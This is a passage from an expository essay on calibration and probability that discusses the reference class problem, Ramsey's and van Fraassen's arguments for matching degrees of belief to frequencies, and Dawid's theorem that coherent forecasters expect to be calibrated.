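Forecasts of 1/2 are calibrated over a population of many runs, each with its own hidden coin, because about half the runs will be rich in heads and half in tails. But an observer normally sees only one run, which will be rich in one or the other. The process is not ergodic, which means roughly that the frequencies in one long run can differ from the average over all possible runs. Each flip taken by itself has the same distribution, so describing the flips one at a time would not reveal this difference.

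A forecaster who may revise the forecast after each flip soon escapes the problem. Each head doubles the odds that the hidden coin landed heads, and each tail halves them. After seven heads and three tails the odds are 16 to 1, and the probability of heads on the next flip is about 0.65. The problem is greatest when a forecaster must make many forecasts before learning any outcome, as is common. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that made forecasts in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended on who won the presidential election. A careful forecaster would average over the two possible winners, so its forecasts could be too high or too low on a whole group of questions at once.

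This also distorts contests between forecasters. Suppose a rival bets that the hidden coin landed heads and gives 2/3 for every flip. The rival's expected Brier score is 0.22 if the bet is right and 0.33 if it is wrong, while the forecaster who says 1/2 expects 0.25 either way. The rival does worse on average (0.28), but still wins half of all contests with many flips. If a second rival bets on tails, the forecaster who says 1/2 will almost never come first, despite giving the best probabilities available. Paleka and colleagues reach the same ranking with a logarithmic score.

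So anyone who reports that a forecaster is calibrated "in expectation" also needs to say how the cases depend on one another. Without that information, the number of cases is a poor guide to how much evidence the record contains. In the example, 900 flips amount to a single observation of the hidden coin.

### Angelina Jolie's 87%

Even when frequencies are stable and well measured, it may be unclear which of them applies to a particular person. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in *The New York Times* about her decision to have both breasts removed. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the number to the website of Myriad Genetics, which stated that people with a mutation in either BRCA1 or BRCA2 have a risk of "up to 87%" of developing breast cancer by age 70. This is an upper value for a group that includes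 carriers of either mutation, and Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat it as her own risk.

She also belonged to many other groups. Carriers who have reached their late thirties without cancer are a different group from carriers at birth, and carriers with her family history are another. Each group has its own frequency. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach named in 1949. Reichenbach observed that we must place an individual case in some class before we can give it a probability, and that the probability depends on the class.

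Reichenbach advised using the most specific class for which we have reliable data. This works well in the invented climate of the previous section, where there are plenty of winter days with a rising barometer to count. But often the narrower class is empty. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the spectators, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

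(As it happens, these particular numbers give the answer away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one person who paid is both a scout and a Canadian, and that must be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

Collecting more information about a person does not necessarily lead us to a single probability. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next 12 months. An insurer can match Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, then add diet and exercise, but each addition leaves fewer people to count, until only Sam remains. The frequency might settle before that point, at what Dawid calls the "deep" risk, but he sees no clear reason why it should and little evidence that it does. A sufficiently detailed description of a coin toss might determine the result, in which case the deep probability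 of heads would be 0 or 1. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter requirement, that no further division of the class should change the frequency. But as Roth and Tolbert point out, nobody can check every possible division with finite data.

A frequency taken from a person's own record is not necessarily that person's own probability either. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to sit a statistics examination. We could estimate his probability of failing from the share of his other examinations that he has failed, or from the share of other students who failed statistics. The first ignores how hard statistics is, and the second ignores how able Karl is. Someone who knew all the results could combine the two, but it is far from obvious how.

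Machine learning does not avoid the problem either. Roth and Tolbert argue that training a model amounts to automatically finding groups of similar cases. They argue that the choice of groups remains open, and cite as evidence the finding that equally accurate neural networks often make different predictions for the same person.

### Who or what has the probability?

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what a number like 87% would have to describe. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that probability is conditional from the start. Jolie has one probability of developing breast cancer given that she carries the gene, another given that she carries it and has reached a certain age, and so on, but no single unconditional probability. These probabilities do not conflict, because they are answers to different questions. Hájek thinks this dissolves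 the metaphysical problem of which probability is the real one. He concedes that an epistemological problem remains, since Jolie still had to decide which probability should guide her.

Höltgen adds that even specifying the condition may not determine the probability. For example, different mortality tables can give different probabilities that a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live to 61.

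Others hold that Jolie had a real risk of her own, although nobody knew it. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), which Dawid wrote with Peter Imrey, shows how this view would fit with the statistics. Each member of a group would have an individual risk, possibly unobservable, and the group's risk would be the average of these. The frequency in a random sample would then estimate that average.

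We may be able to learn only the average risk from outcomes. Every carrier in one large population might have a risk of exactly 87%, while in another, 87% of carriers are certain to develop cancer and the rest are certain not to. If we draw a carrier at random from either population, the probability of cancer is 0.87, so random samples of outcomes from the two will look alike. We could tell the populations apart only with further information about the carriers, and using it would mean choosing new reference classes.

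Attempts to measure the uncertainty of an individual risk have gone wrong here. In a dispute about tools for predicting violence, Stephen Hart and two colleagues compared the tools to a card game that a player wins 75% of the time. They gave the player's success rate a 95% interval of 74 to 76% over 10,000 deals and 12 to 99% over a single deal. Dawid objects that the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100%, which no such interval usefully describes. The chance of winning is not in doubt either, since a player who knows that three of the four suits win knows that it is 75% on every deal.

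In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist and holds that a risk is always relative to some body of information. We should use better information when we can get it. But more detailed information makes it harder to give probabilities that match the frequencies, because there are fewer similar cases to learn from. Dawid suggests that it may be worth restricting the assessment at a parole hearing to a few characteristics, which the law could even specify. The assessment would be less detailed, but evaluators could check it against what happened to other prisoners.

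Höltgen goes further and assigns the probability to the prediction method. The method first reduces the situation to an abstraction, such as "a woman with this mutation", and then applies a predictor, in this case a table of frequencies. A doctor who used a different abstraction or table would get a different number, and neither number would be a property of Jolie. Höltgen thinks Jolie was entitled to call 87% her risk, provided she understood it as constructed by a method.

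Höltgen applies this even to gambling. To predict a throw of a fair 20-sided die, we ignore the table and the croupier, keep only the symmetry of the die, and give each face a probability of 1/20. This probability looks like a physical fact because nobody in the casino can predict the throw better. But in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and they used it successfully in casinos.

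On this view, the reference class problem is not really a problem, because different methods are calibrated on different sets and we should choose one that we can expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about. This explains well where the 87% came from and why another clinic might have given a different figure. It is less help to Jolie in choosing between the two clinics, because her decision was a single case, and no method can be calibrated on a single case unless it predicts the outcome perfectly. Höltgen accepts that we can't hope for calibration on a small set of grave decisions, such as those about breast cancer treatment, though a method's good past record still gives some reason to trust it.

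The problem is easier to handle when the same methods make predictions about many people. If two models disagree substantially about many people, those people are themselves a reference class, and their outcomes can show that at least one model is wrong. In the invented climate, for example, the season and barometer forecasters disagree about winter days with a rising barometer, and the frequency of rain on those days shows that both need correcting. Roth and Tolbert conclude that two equally well-justified models cannot keep making very different predictions for a large share of the population, but they accept that the problem remains for a prediction about one individual.

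## Why a degree of belief should answer to frequencies

A frequency describes many cases, while a degree of belief about tomorrow's rain or one patient's cancer concerns only one, so it is not obvious why the frequency should constrain the belief. In *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926) answered that we should look at the habit that produced the belief. A habit operates in many cases, so we can count how often it leads to truth.

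### Ramsey's toadstools

Ramsey thought the laws of probability belong to a logic of consistency, which requires that a person's beliefs not contradict one another. But consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong, so he also wanted a "logic of truth" to cover what it is reasonable to believe. The highest ideal would be to hold only true opinions and be certain of them, but he considered this more suitable for God than for human beings. People think by general rules, which he called habits whether learned or instinctive, so he asked which habits would be best for them to have.

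Ramsey's main example is a person who sees that a toadstool is yellow and infers that it is unwholesome. If this person will always think the same way about yellow toadstools, Ramsey argues, the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. We can judge a single opinion on its own only by whether it is true. But we can judge a habit by how close its degree of belief comes to the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth, and then judge the opinion by the habit.

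Ramsey applies this widely. Someone who sees lightning should expect thunder to the degree that thunder follows it. Our confidence in a memory should depend on how often events we remembered with that kind of feeling really happened. Even induction is reasonable because it is a useful habit in a world where it mostly leads to true opinions. Ramsey admits that we need induction to find this out, but he sees nothing wrong with this circularity, since we also need memory to test how accurate memory is.

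He says little about why the proportion is best, only that it follows from the meaning of "degree of belief". Williams and Pettigrew (2023), in *Consequences of Calibration*, connect his claim to proper scoring rules. Suppose there are ten yellow toadstools, eight of them unwholesome, and a person must have the same degree of belief c about each. The total squared error is

8(1 − c)² + 2c²

This is 2.5 for c = 0.5 and 2.0 for c = 1, and it reaches its minimum of 1.6 at c = 0.8. Absolute error, which is not a proper score, is lowest at c = 1, so minimizing it would require the person to be certain that every yellow toadstool is unwholesome.

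Williams and Pettigrew turn Ramsey's remark into a test for measures of accuracy. A measure passes if, for any finite set of statements, the best single degree of belief to hold in all of them is the share that are true. They prove that among measures that add up a continuous score for each statement, the ones that pass are exactly the strictly proper scoring rules, under which an honest report has a better expected score than any other. To see why, suppose eight of ten statements are true and someone believes each of them to degree c. The average penalty is 0.8 times the penalty when a statement is true plus 0.2 times the penalty when it is false. Someone who believes a single statement to degree 0.8 and reports c has the same expected penalty, so the same value of c minimizes both.

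### Which habit?

In *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, Tang (2025) reads Ramsey as an early reliabilist. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, such as looking carefully in good light, and unjustified if it comes from an unreliable process, such as wishful thinking. Alvin Goldman and William Alston developed this view decades after Ramsey. The view needs some adjustment for degrees of belief, because a belief of degree 0.6 is neither true nor false.

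One adjustment requires the process to be calibrated given the output, so that 60% of the statements it leads a person to believe to degree 0.6 are true. Tang objects that a constant forecaster meets this requirement, such as one in Bali who announces the overall 70% chance of rain every morning. A person whose beliefs came from such a process would still believe in rain to degree 0.7 after seeing evidence that made rain almost certain, and under this proposal that belief would be justified.

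In Tang's own account, from 2016, whether a degree of belief is justified depends on its grounds, which are the experiences or other beliefs on which the person bases it. First, the objective probability that the belief is true, given its ground, must be close to the degree of belief. Second, the person must have no more inclusive ground that would give a clearly different probability. For example, a person who seems to see rain may be justified in believing to degree 0.9 that it is raining. But if they also believe that their eyesight is unreliable, and rain is much less probable given both the experience and that belief, then 0.9 is not justified. The account resembles calibration at each input, where the input is everything the person has to go on. The Balinese forecaster fails the second condition because the clouds and the season were also available as grounds.

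Both accounts still need a rule for which cases belong together. Alston explains the objective probability as the frequency of truth in similar cases, such as looking at a cat from a similar distance in similar light. But any belief comes from many processes at once, some described more narrowly than others, and their success rates can differ. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it is the reference class problem in another form. It is also unclear which toadstools to count. Ramsey counts all yellow toadstools, but Tang points out that an account like Alston's would count only those that the person believes to be yellow. If most of the unwholesome yellow toadstools were invisible, the two proportions could be very different.

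Ramsey recognized the difficulty in notes from 1928, where he observes that a person may have acquired a habit through an accidentally misleading experience, in which case we should look to the wider habit of forming such habits. In a card game that people very rarely play, a particular combination may have come up too few times to give a useful proportion. He also imagines knowing the death rate for men of 60, and knowing 20 red-haired men of 60 who all lived to 70, and asks what he should expect of another red-haired man of 60. He doesn't think one answer is really reasonable and the other really unreasonable. He would put the evidence before himself and let it act on his mind.

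Ramsey gives a standard for the degree of belief that a given habit should produce, but no general method for choosing between habits. He did not think this mattered much, because he saw no need for an exact definition of "reasonable". He also warned that counting more facts as relevant would not produce one. If we counted every fact, asking whether it is reasonable to believe something would be as hard as asking whether it is true.

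### Van Fraassen's argument from vindication

Van Fraassen avoids having to choose a reference class by asking a less demanding question, which he takes from John Maynard Keynes. He asks why degrees of belief based on frequencies should obey the laws of probability at all.

Degrees of belief taken from frequencies can violate the laws of probability, even though frequencies themselves obey them. Van Fraassen gives an example from Toronto. When asked for the chance of precipitation today, he consults an almanac, finds that about one day in five has some, and answers 1/5. When asked about snow, he looks outside, sees a cold, overcast December day, and answers 1/3. Each number might be a correct frequency for its own class of days, but snow is a kind of precipitation, so he has given the more specific event the higher probability. A frequentist could try to prevent this with rules for choosing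 reference classes, but would then have to explain why it is rational to follow them.

Van Fraassen's alternative begins with the view that a person who says rain seems likely is mainly expressing an attitude, not just reporting a fact about their own mind. He compares this with promising. If a man promises you a horse and never delivers it, he can't excuse himself by saying that he only made a false statement about what he was doing.

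We can ask whether an attitude is reasonable at the time, and later whether events have vindicated it. For example, a decision to spend the evening at the theatre may be reasonable given the reviews and the ticket price, but whether it is vindicated depends on how good the performance is and what else happens that evening. The two evaluations are connected, because a decision is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it.

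Bayesians already use this connection. They read a degree of belief as a willingness to bet at certain odds, and count it as vindicated if the bets don't lose money. By the Dutch book theorem, a person whose odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Van Fraassen keeps the structure of this argument but replaces betting with calibration. If the purpose of a probability judgement is to be a reliable guide to actual frequencies, then calibration vindicates it. His calibration lemma, described earlier, supports using calibration this way. A set of judgements is therefore unreasonable if no possible outcome would make it calibrated.

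Ordinary calibration is too weak for this purpose because it groups judgements only by the probability they state. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions on each of 100 days.

| Event | Probability given each day | Days on which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rain or snow | 0.5 | 50 |
| Rain, snow or hail | 0.3 | 60 |

A forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to 200 statements, and 60 of them, or 30%, are true. The 0.5 forecasts are also perfectly calibrated. Yet the forecaster gives "rain or snow" a higher probability than "rain, snow or hail", even though the second is true whenever the first is and so can't be less probable. Van Fraassen therefore sorts the statements by event as well as by the probability they were given. This form of calibration on groups shows that the statements given 0.3 fall into groups where the frequency of true statements is 0 or 0.6.

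Van Fraassen also has to allow for small numbers of cases, since over ten days, for example, the only possible frequencies are multiples of a tenth. He therefore asks whether the judgements could come as close to calibration as we like if there were more cases. He allows only added cases in which the person gives all the events in question the same probabilities as in the original cases. Otherwise a person could give a probability of 1/6 to rain and also 1/6 to no rain, then add a thousand throws of a die with a probability of 1/6 for an ace, and look well calibrated over all 1,002 statements. He calls judgements frequency coherent if, for any chosen distance, however small, some possible set of outcomes in such cases would bring every judgement within that distance of the corresponding frequency.

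He then proves that judgements are frequency coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability. First suppose they do, for example with 0.2 for rain only, 0.3 for snow only and 0.5 for a dry day. Then we can imagine ten days on which the forecaster gives these numbers, two with only rain, three with only snow and five dry. If the probabilities are not simple fractions, a larger set of days can match them as closely as we like.

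Now suppose that the judgements break a law. In any set of days, the frequencies satisfy

freq(A or B) + freq(A and B) = freq(A) + freq(B)

because each side counts the days with both events twice and the days with only one of them once. If the forecaster's four probabilities miss this equation by an amount d, their distances from the four frequencies must add up to at least d. At least one distance is then d/4 or more, however many days we add. (Van Fraassen writes that it must be at least d. His inequality gives only a quarter of that, but any fixed amount is enough for the proof.) The remaining laws are easier. An impossible event has frequency 0 in every set of days, a certain event has frequency 1, and no frequency lies outside that range.

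In Toronto, the forecast probability of snow is 2/15 higher than that of precipitation. Snow cannot be more frequent than precipitation on the days with those forecasts, so at least one forecast must differ from the actual frequency by at least 1/15. The almanac and the view from the window may both be accurate, but a forecaster who announces both numbers cannot be calibrated on those days.

The theorem removes some of the need for rules about reference classes. If someone assigns probability 0.2 to rain all day and 0.3 to dry weather all day, they must assign 0.5 to one or the other happening, and they don't need another reference class to get that number. The first two numbers remain a matter of judgement. Van Fraassen accepts this because he thinks rationality limits what a person may believe but need not determine a single answer.

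Frequency coherence allows a very wide range of forecasts. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance every day in the Sahara is frequency coherent, because it could rain there on 90% of days. The theorem shows that degrees of belief must fit together as frequencies do, but showing that they should match the actual frequencies requires a further argument, such as Ramsey's. The theorem also has little force for anyone who denies that probability judgements aim to indicate frequencies.

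### The ratio rule and another route to the laws

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen derives the laws of probability from actual calibration on finite sets, where the forecasts must add up to the number of events that occur. A set of negative forecasts cannot be calibrated, because its sum is below zero. If we add an event that is certain to happen, a calibrated set stays calibrated only if the forecast for that event is 1. And if we replace separate forecasts for two events that cannot both happen with one forecast that either happens, the set stays calibrated only if the new forecast is the sum of the old ones.

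The same method gives the rule for conditional probability. Take 100 days on which a forecaster has the same information each morning. It rains on 40 of them, and on 10 of those it also thunders. The forecaster gives rain 0.4 and rain with thunder 0.1 every day, and is calibrated on both, since the forecasts add up to 40 and 10. To be calibrated on thunder over the 40 rainy days, the forecaster should give thunder a probability of 10/40, or 0.25, if it rains. This equals the probability of rain with thunder divided by the probability of rain.

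We can check this forecast only on the 40 rainy days. If it is r each time, the forecasts add up to 40r. There are 10 days with thunder among them, so calibration requires 40r = 10, or r = 0.25. In general, let d be the number of days, A thunder and B rain. The number of rainy days is p(B) × d and the number of days with both is p(A and B) × d, so

p(A | B) × p(B) × d = p(A and B) × d

and therefore

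p(A | B) = p(A and B) / p(B)

as long as p(B) is not zero. Textbooks often present this ratio as the definition of conditional probability, but here it is a condition that a forecaster has to meet to be calibrated on the rainy days. The overall frequency of thunder would not do. If it also thundered on five dry days, that frequency would be 0.15, and a forecaster who used it on the rainy days would predict 6 thunderstorms there instead of 10.

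The calculation also applies to a forecaster who waits until it starts raining and then gives a probability of thunder. That forecaster should move to 0.25, which agrees with Ramsey's rule that our belief in something after an observation should equal our earlier belief in it given that observation. All this assumes that the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.1 were calibrated. Höltgen concludes only that every forecaster has some reason to obey the laws of probability, not that every forecaster must, because the sets of events in these derivations are quite specific.

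Ramsey's toadstools provide another argument for the laws. Williams and Pettigrew explain that if a person's degrees of belief break the laws, then for every strictly proper measure of the kind that passes their test, some degrees of belief that obey the laws will score better whatever happens. In the Toronto example, we can replace the forecasts of 1/5 and 1/3 with 4/15 for both events. The table gives the total squared error of each pair.

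| What happens | 1/5 for precipitation, 1/3 for snow | 4/15 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.084 | 1.076 |
| Precipitation but no snow | 0.751 | 0.609 |
| No precipitation | 0.151 | 0.142 |

The second pair has the lower error in every row, so we can prefer it without knowing the weather. Unlike van Fraassen's argument, this one does not require any further days like today.

### Does calibration reward dishonesty?

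Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 that a forecaster who tries to be calibrated over a short run has a reason to hedge. For example, a forecaster might believe that the probability of rain is 0.9 today and, independently, 0.1 tomorrow. The forecaster will be penalized only for miscalibration, measured as in Murphy's formula by the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days given that forecast.

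Honest forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 put each day in its own group, with a frequency of 0 or 1. The expected penalty is then 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. If the forecaster says 0.5 on both days, they form one group. The penalty is zero if it rains on exactly one of the two days, which has an 82% chance, and 0.25 otherwise. The expected penalty is therefore 0.18 × 0.25, or 0.045. The forecaster can halve the expected penalty by concealing almost everything they know about the weather.

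*Truthfulness* has since become a technical requirement for measures of calibration. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues study forecasters who predict one outcome after another. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster can approximately minimize the expected penalty by giving the probability they actually believe at each step.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce drew on Seidenfeld's work to argue that we should not aim for calibration. Someone who gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation is always perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the two is true. Someone who gives 0.6 to the statement and 0.4 to its negation is not calibrated, but if the statement is true, both numbers are closer to the truth.

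These examples show that nobody should choose or pay forecasters by calibration alone. The Brier score, which also rewards refinement, gives the honest forecaster in the two-day example the better expected score, 0.09 against 0.25. But the examples don't show that calibration is unimportant. Van Fraassen compares it with truth in a scientific theory. We want theories to be informative as well as true, and the two aims conflict because a bolder theory is more likely to be false. An uninformative theory can be true, just as a constant forecast can be calibrated, but we don't conclude that truth doesn't matter. Calibration can likewise be a constraint on forecasts without being their whole purpose.

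Williams and Pettigrew answer Joyce by returning to Ramsey's assumption that the person will think in the same way about all yellow toadstools. Their test compares only degrees of belief that are the same for every statement in a set. It ranks 0.5 for both the statement and its negation above 0.6 for both, but does not compare 0.5 for both with 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. They extend the idea to a person who divides statements into several cells and treats all those in the same cell alike. The best degree of belief for each cell is then the share of its statements that are true. If every statement has its own cell, the best degree of belief is 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. So they regard calibration as a more general form of accuracy, in which the standard depends on which cases a person treats alike. The hedging forecaster was right to choose 0.5 for a cell that contained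 both days, but had no good reason to put them in the same cell.

Levinstein criticized an earlier account by Pettigrew that measured accuracy partly by how far a person's beliefs were from being calibrated. He argued that if calibration is valuable, a theory based on accuracy should explain why instead of assuming it. He also objected that calibration is a property of a whole set of beliefs, so the value of one belief would depend on what else the person believes. Williams and Pettigrew think their new test avoids this problem. Once we know which statements a person treats alike and what share of them are true, we can compare each degree of belief with that share without looking at the person's other degrees of belief.

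Hedging matters most in short runs, because a coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes expects to be calibrated in the long run without aiming for it. This follows from a theorem of Dawid's, which the next section explains.

### Chance instead of frequency

The philosopher David Lewis tied degrees of belief to objective chance instead of frequency. His Principal Principle (1980) states roughly that if you know the chance of an event, your degree of belief in it should equal that chance. In symbols,

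Cr(A | the chance of A is x) = x

where Cr is a person's degree of belief. The principle does not apply if the person also has evidence about the outcome that bypasses the chance, such as a report from someone who has already seen the coin land.

A chance in Lewis's sense belongs to a single event, so the principle does not need a reference class. Even if a coin is tossed only once, the chance of heads before the toss can be 1/2, and a reasonable degree of belief in heads can be 1/2 too. If Angelina Jolie had a known chance of developing breast cancer, then under the principle her degree of belief that she would develop it should equal that chance, however many groups she belonged to.

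It is hard to find out what the chances are, or whether there are any. Evidence about chances usually comes from frequencies, so we still have to decide which past cases are relevant. Lewis also thought that objective chance depends on indeterminism. If physical laws already settle whether it will rain tomorrow, there is no 30% chance for a forecaster to match. Calibration avoids this problem, because it can rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast whether or not the weather is deterministic. Höltgen counts this as an advantage of basing probability on calibration.

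Lewis's later work brings chances closer to frequencies. In 1994 he proposed that chances are those given by the probabilistic laws of the best system, which is the true description of the world that best balances simplicity and strength. Ramsey had considered something similar for his rare card game, noting that when there are too few actual cases, we sometimes mean the chance according to our theory of the world. But he also suggested that we might not need this idea, because very general habits have so many instances that a theory would have to be wrong if its chances differed from the actual proportions.

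The two standards can still lead to different conclusions, as they do for the hidden coin of the previous section. Once that coin has landed, the chance of heads on every later flip is either 2/3 or 1/3, so by the Principal Principle a forecaster who does not know which should believe in heads to degree 1/2. Whether this habit meets Ramsey's standard depends on which flips are counted, because heads come up on half of the flips across many such runs but not within any one run.

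## Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated, and when it is not

A forecaster is coherent if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. A coherent forecaster can still make terrible forecasts, like the earlier 90% chance of rain every day in the Sahara. Yet any coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes along the way must expect to be calibrated. Dawid proved this in 1982 and thought it counted against coherence as a standard of rationality.

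### Dawid's theorem

Each evening the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing everything that has happened so far, including how its earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster starts with a single probability distribution over every possible course of events, and all its forecasts come from that distribution. It need not think that the days are independent or alike.

Someone else now checks the forecasts with a selection rule, which picks out a set of days for testing. The rule may use anything the forecaster knows the evening before, including the forecast itself, but not what happens on the day. It could select Mondays, days after rain, or days with a forecast between 29% and 31%, but not the wet days themselves.

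The theorem concerns rules that select infinitely many days. Under the forecaster's own distribution, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on the selected days shrinks to zero with probability one. If the forecasts on those days converge to 30%, the forecaster is therefore certain that the frequency of rain converges to 30% too. The same holds if the rule selects only the winter days among them. The event can also change from day to day. For example, a forecaster who announces a 75% interval for each day's maximum temperature expects 75% of the intervals to contain it.

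The proof treats each forecast as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The profit on the ticket is the outcome minus the forecast. The forecaster considers every ticket fairly priced, so the expected profit is zero given everything it knows the evening before. A selection rule chooses in advance which tickets to buy, and no such choice among fair tickets makes them profitable on average.

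The total profit could still wander a long way from zero, so Dawid has to show that it stays small compared with the number of days. Let e₁, e₂, … be the profits on the selected days, and consider the sum

Sₙ = e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

Each new term has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier terms were, which makes the sum a martingale, the mathematician's model of a fair game. It also means that the products of different terms average zero, so the expected value of Sₙ² is just the sum of the expected squares. The variance of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 is at most 1/4, so

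E[Sₙ²] ≤ ¼ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41

A martingale with bounded squares converges to a finite limit with probability one. By Kronecker's lemma, if Sₙ converges, then the average profit (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n goes to zero. This average is the frequency of rain minus the average forecast.

The theorem depends on feedback. It covers a forecaster who sees each flip before predicting the next, but not the one who had to predict in advance every flip after the hidden coin.

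A coherent forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane imagines a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects perfect calibration, but Kadane thinks it will not take many days to prove them wrong. Kim calls a machine "self-assured" to be calibrated if calibration has probability one under the machine's own distribution, which is all that coherence provides. A machine is "truly guaranteed" to be calibrated if calibration has probability one under the true distribution.

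### Selecting the days after rain

The forecaster is right to expect calibration if its prior gives some weight to every part of a family of models, one of those models generates the weather, and enough data would identify that model. Its forecasts then approach the true probabilities and will be calibrated. If no model in the family generates the weather, the forecasts may be miscalibrated, and whether this is detected depends on the selection rule.

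In Dawid's example, the forecaster believes that rain falls independently each day with the same unknown probability, and at the start it considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. After r wet days out of n, it gives rain on the next day a probability of

(r + 1)/(n + 2)

After three wet days out of four, for instance, the forecast is 4/6, or about 67%. As the record grows, the forecast approaches the overall frequency r/n.

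Suppose the weather actually follows a Markov chain, in which the probability of rain depends on whether it rained the day before. Say it rains on 70% of the days after a wet day and on 20% of the days after a dry one. The long-run share of wet days, q, must satisfy q = 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q), so q is 0.4, and the forecasts settle near 40%. On average, 1,000 days would look like this.

| Days selected | Number of days | Average forecast | Wet days | Frequency of rain |
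|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 0.4 |
| Days after a wet day | 400 | 0.4 | 280 | 0.7 |
| Days after a dry day | 600 | 0.4 | 120 | 0.2 |

If we group the days by forecast, they all fall into the first row and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Dawid considers this a poor test of the forecaster's model, because the overall frequency converges under all but pathological processes, and these forecasts will then match it. Selecting the days after rain tests the model's mistaken assumption that yesterday's weather makes no difference.

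If a forecaster kept separate counts for days that follow a wet day and days that follow a dry day, its forecasts would approach 70% and 20% respectively, and it would pass all three tests. Its long-run Brier score would be 0.18 instead of 0.24. It might still fail a test on days that follow two wet days, if the weather depends on more than the previous day.

In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid proves that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his criterion of calibration, by passing every test of this kind, must agree in the long run. The reason is simple if the rules for selecting days can use both sets of forecasts. If one forecaster were above the other by more than five percentage points on infinitely many days, a rule could select those days. The two average forecasts would then stay at least five points apart, so the frequency of rain could not match both.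 Dawid proposes to treat the agreed values as the correct, objective probabilities for that particular sequence of outcomes. These probabilities don't require repeated trials of the same event, but they depend on the information the forecasters use.

### Certain of being calibrated

Dawid saw a paradox in his own theorem, which requires a coherent forecaster to be completely sure of being calibrated. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, as the quiz-takers and the forecasters in Salt Lake City were, and no sensible person is completely sure of being an exception.

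Suppose a forecaster announces a median for each day's maximum temperature, a value it thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or not. To the forecaster, each day is like an independent toss of a fair coin, with heads meaning that the temperature exceeds the median. If this happens on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster must regard it as a coincidence with a probability below one in a billion, and must still give a probability of 1/2 to the temperature exceeding the next day's median.

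A coherent forecaster cannot recalibrate a probability that already takes everything it knows into account, including its past errors. Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days to which I gave a 30% chance of rain. I might treat those days as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and say 20% the next time I am inclined to say 30%. Dawid objects that this gives two probabilities to one event. That would make sense if 30% were my opinion before I looked at the record and 20% my opinion afterwards. But if I get feedback, I already had the record when I arrived at 30%, so I have learned nothing since that would justify changing to 20%.

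This conflicts with what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, that we should not give probability zero to anything that could happen. The rule needs an exception for events we can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board, but Dawid does not think we can ignore the possibility of being miscalibrated. He concludes that forecasters should treat their own beliefs as doctors treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, using it while it works and modifying or discarding it when its predictions clearly conflict with what happens. He admits that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will work better than staying coherent.

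Kadane replies that the forecaster in the theorem is not much like a person. To have that forecaster's distribution, a person would have to anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory, and state in advance how each would affect their forecasts. Anyone who had done this would already have decided how to respond to a run of 80 hot days and would have nothing left to revise. Kadane adds that no finite record can contradict a statement about a limit. These points remove much of the paradox for real people, since someone who recalibrates may only be correcting a rough statement of their beliefs. But they also mean that the theorem gives real people no assurance of being calibrated.

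In 1982, Kadane and Sarah Lichtenstein had already reached an early version of another result about recalibration. It concerns corrections that depend only on the number announced. Suppose someone turns every 20% into 5%. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of five temperature ranges, one of which must occur, the corrected probabilities add up to 25%. The general result is that, under certain assumptions, any correction of this type that changes a number violates the laws of probability. A correction that takes the event into account can obey them, for example by lowering the forecasts of rain and raising the forecasts of no rain. Listeners can still correct somebody else's forecasts, since they have their own beliefs about the forecaster.

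Other subjectivists were less troubled. Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, also shows that every coherent opinion is well calibrated in its own terms. He suggests that a subjectivist may attribute a bad record to luck, but must balance this against a sense that their own knowledge was inadequate. Mark Schervish, in a 1985 comment quoted in the forum thread *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, doubts that calibration has any role in induction. He thinks the purpose of induction is to learn what we can from the past and adjust our uncertainty accordingly, not to determine eventually what nature will do. This view is consistent, but it gives up the check that made calibration attractive, because the person who expects rain on odd-numbered days also adjusts coherently to the past.

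### Weather that defeats any fixed rule

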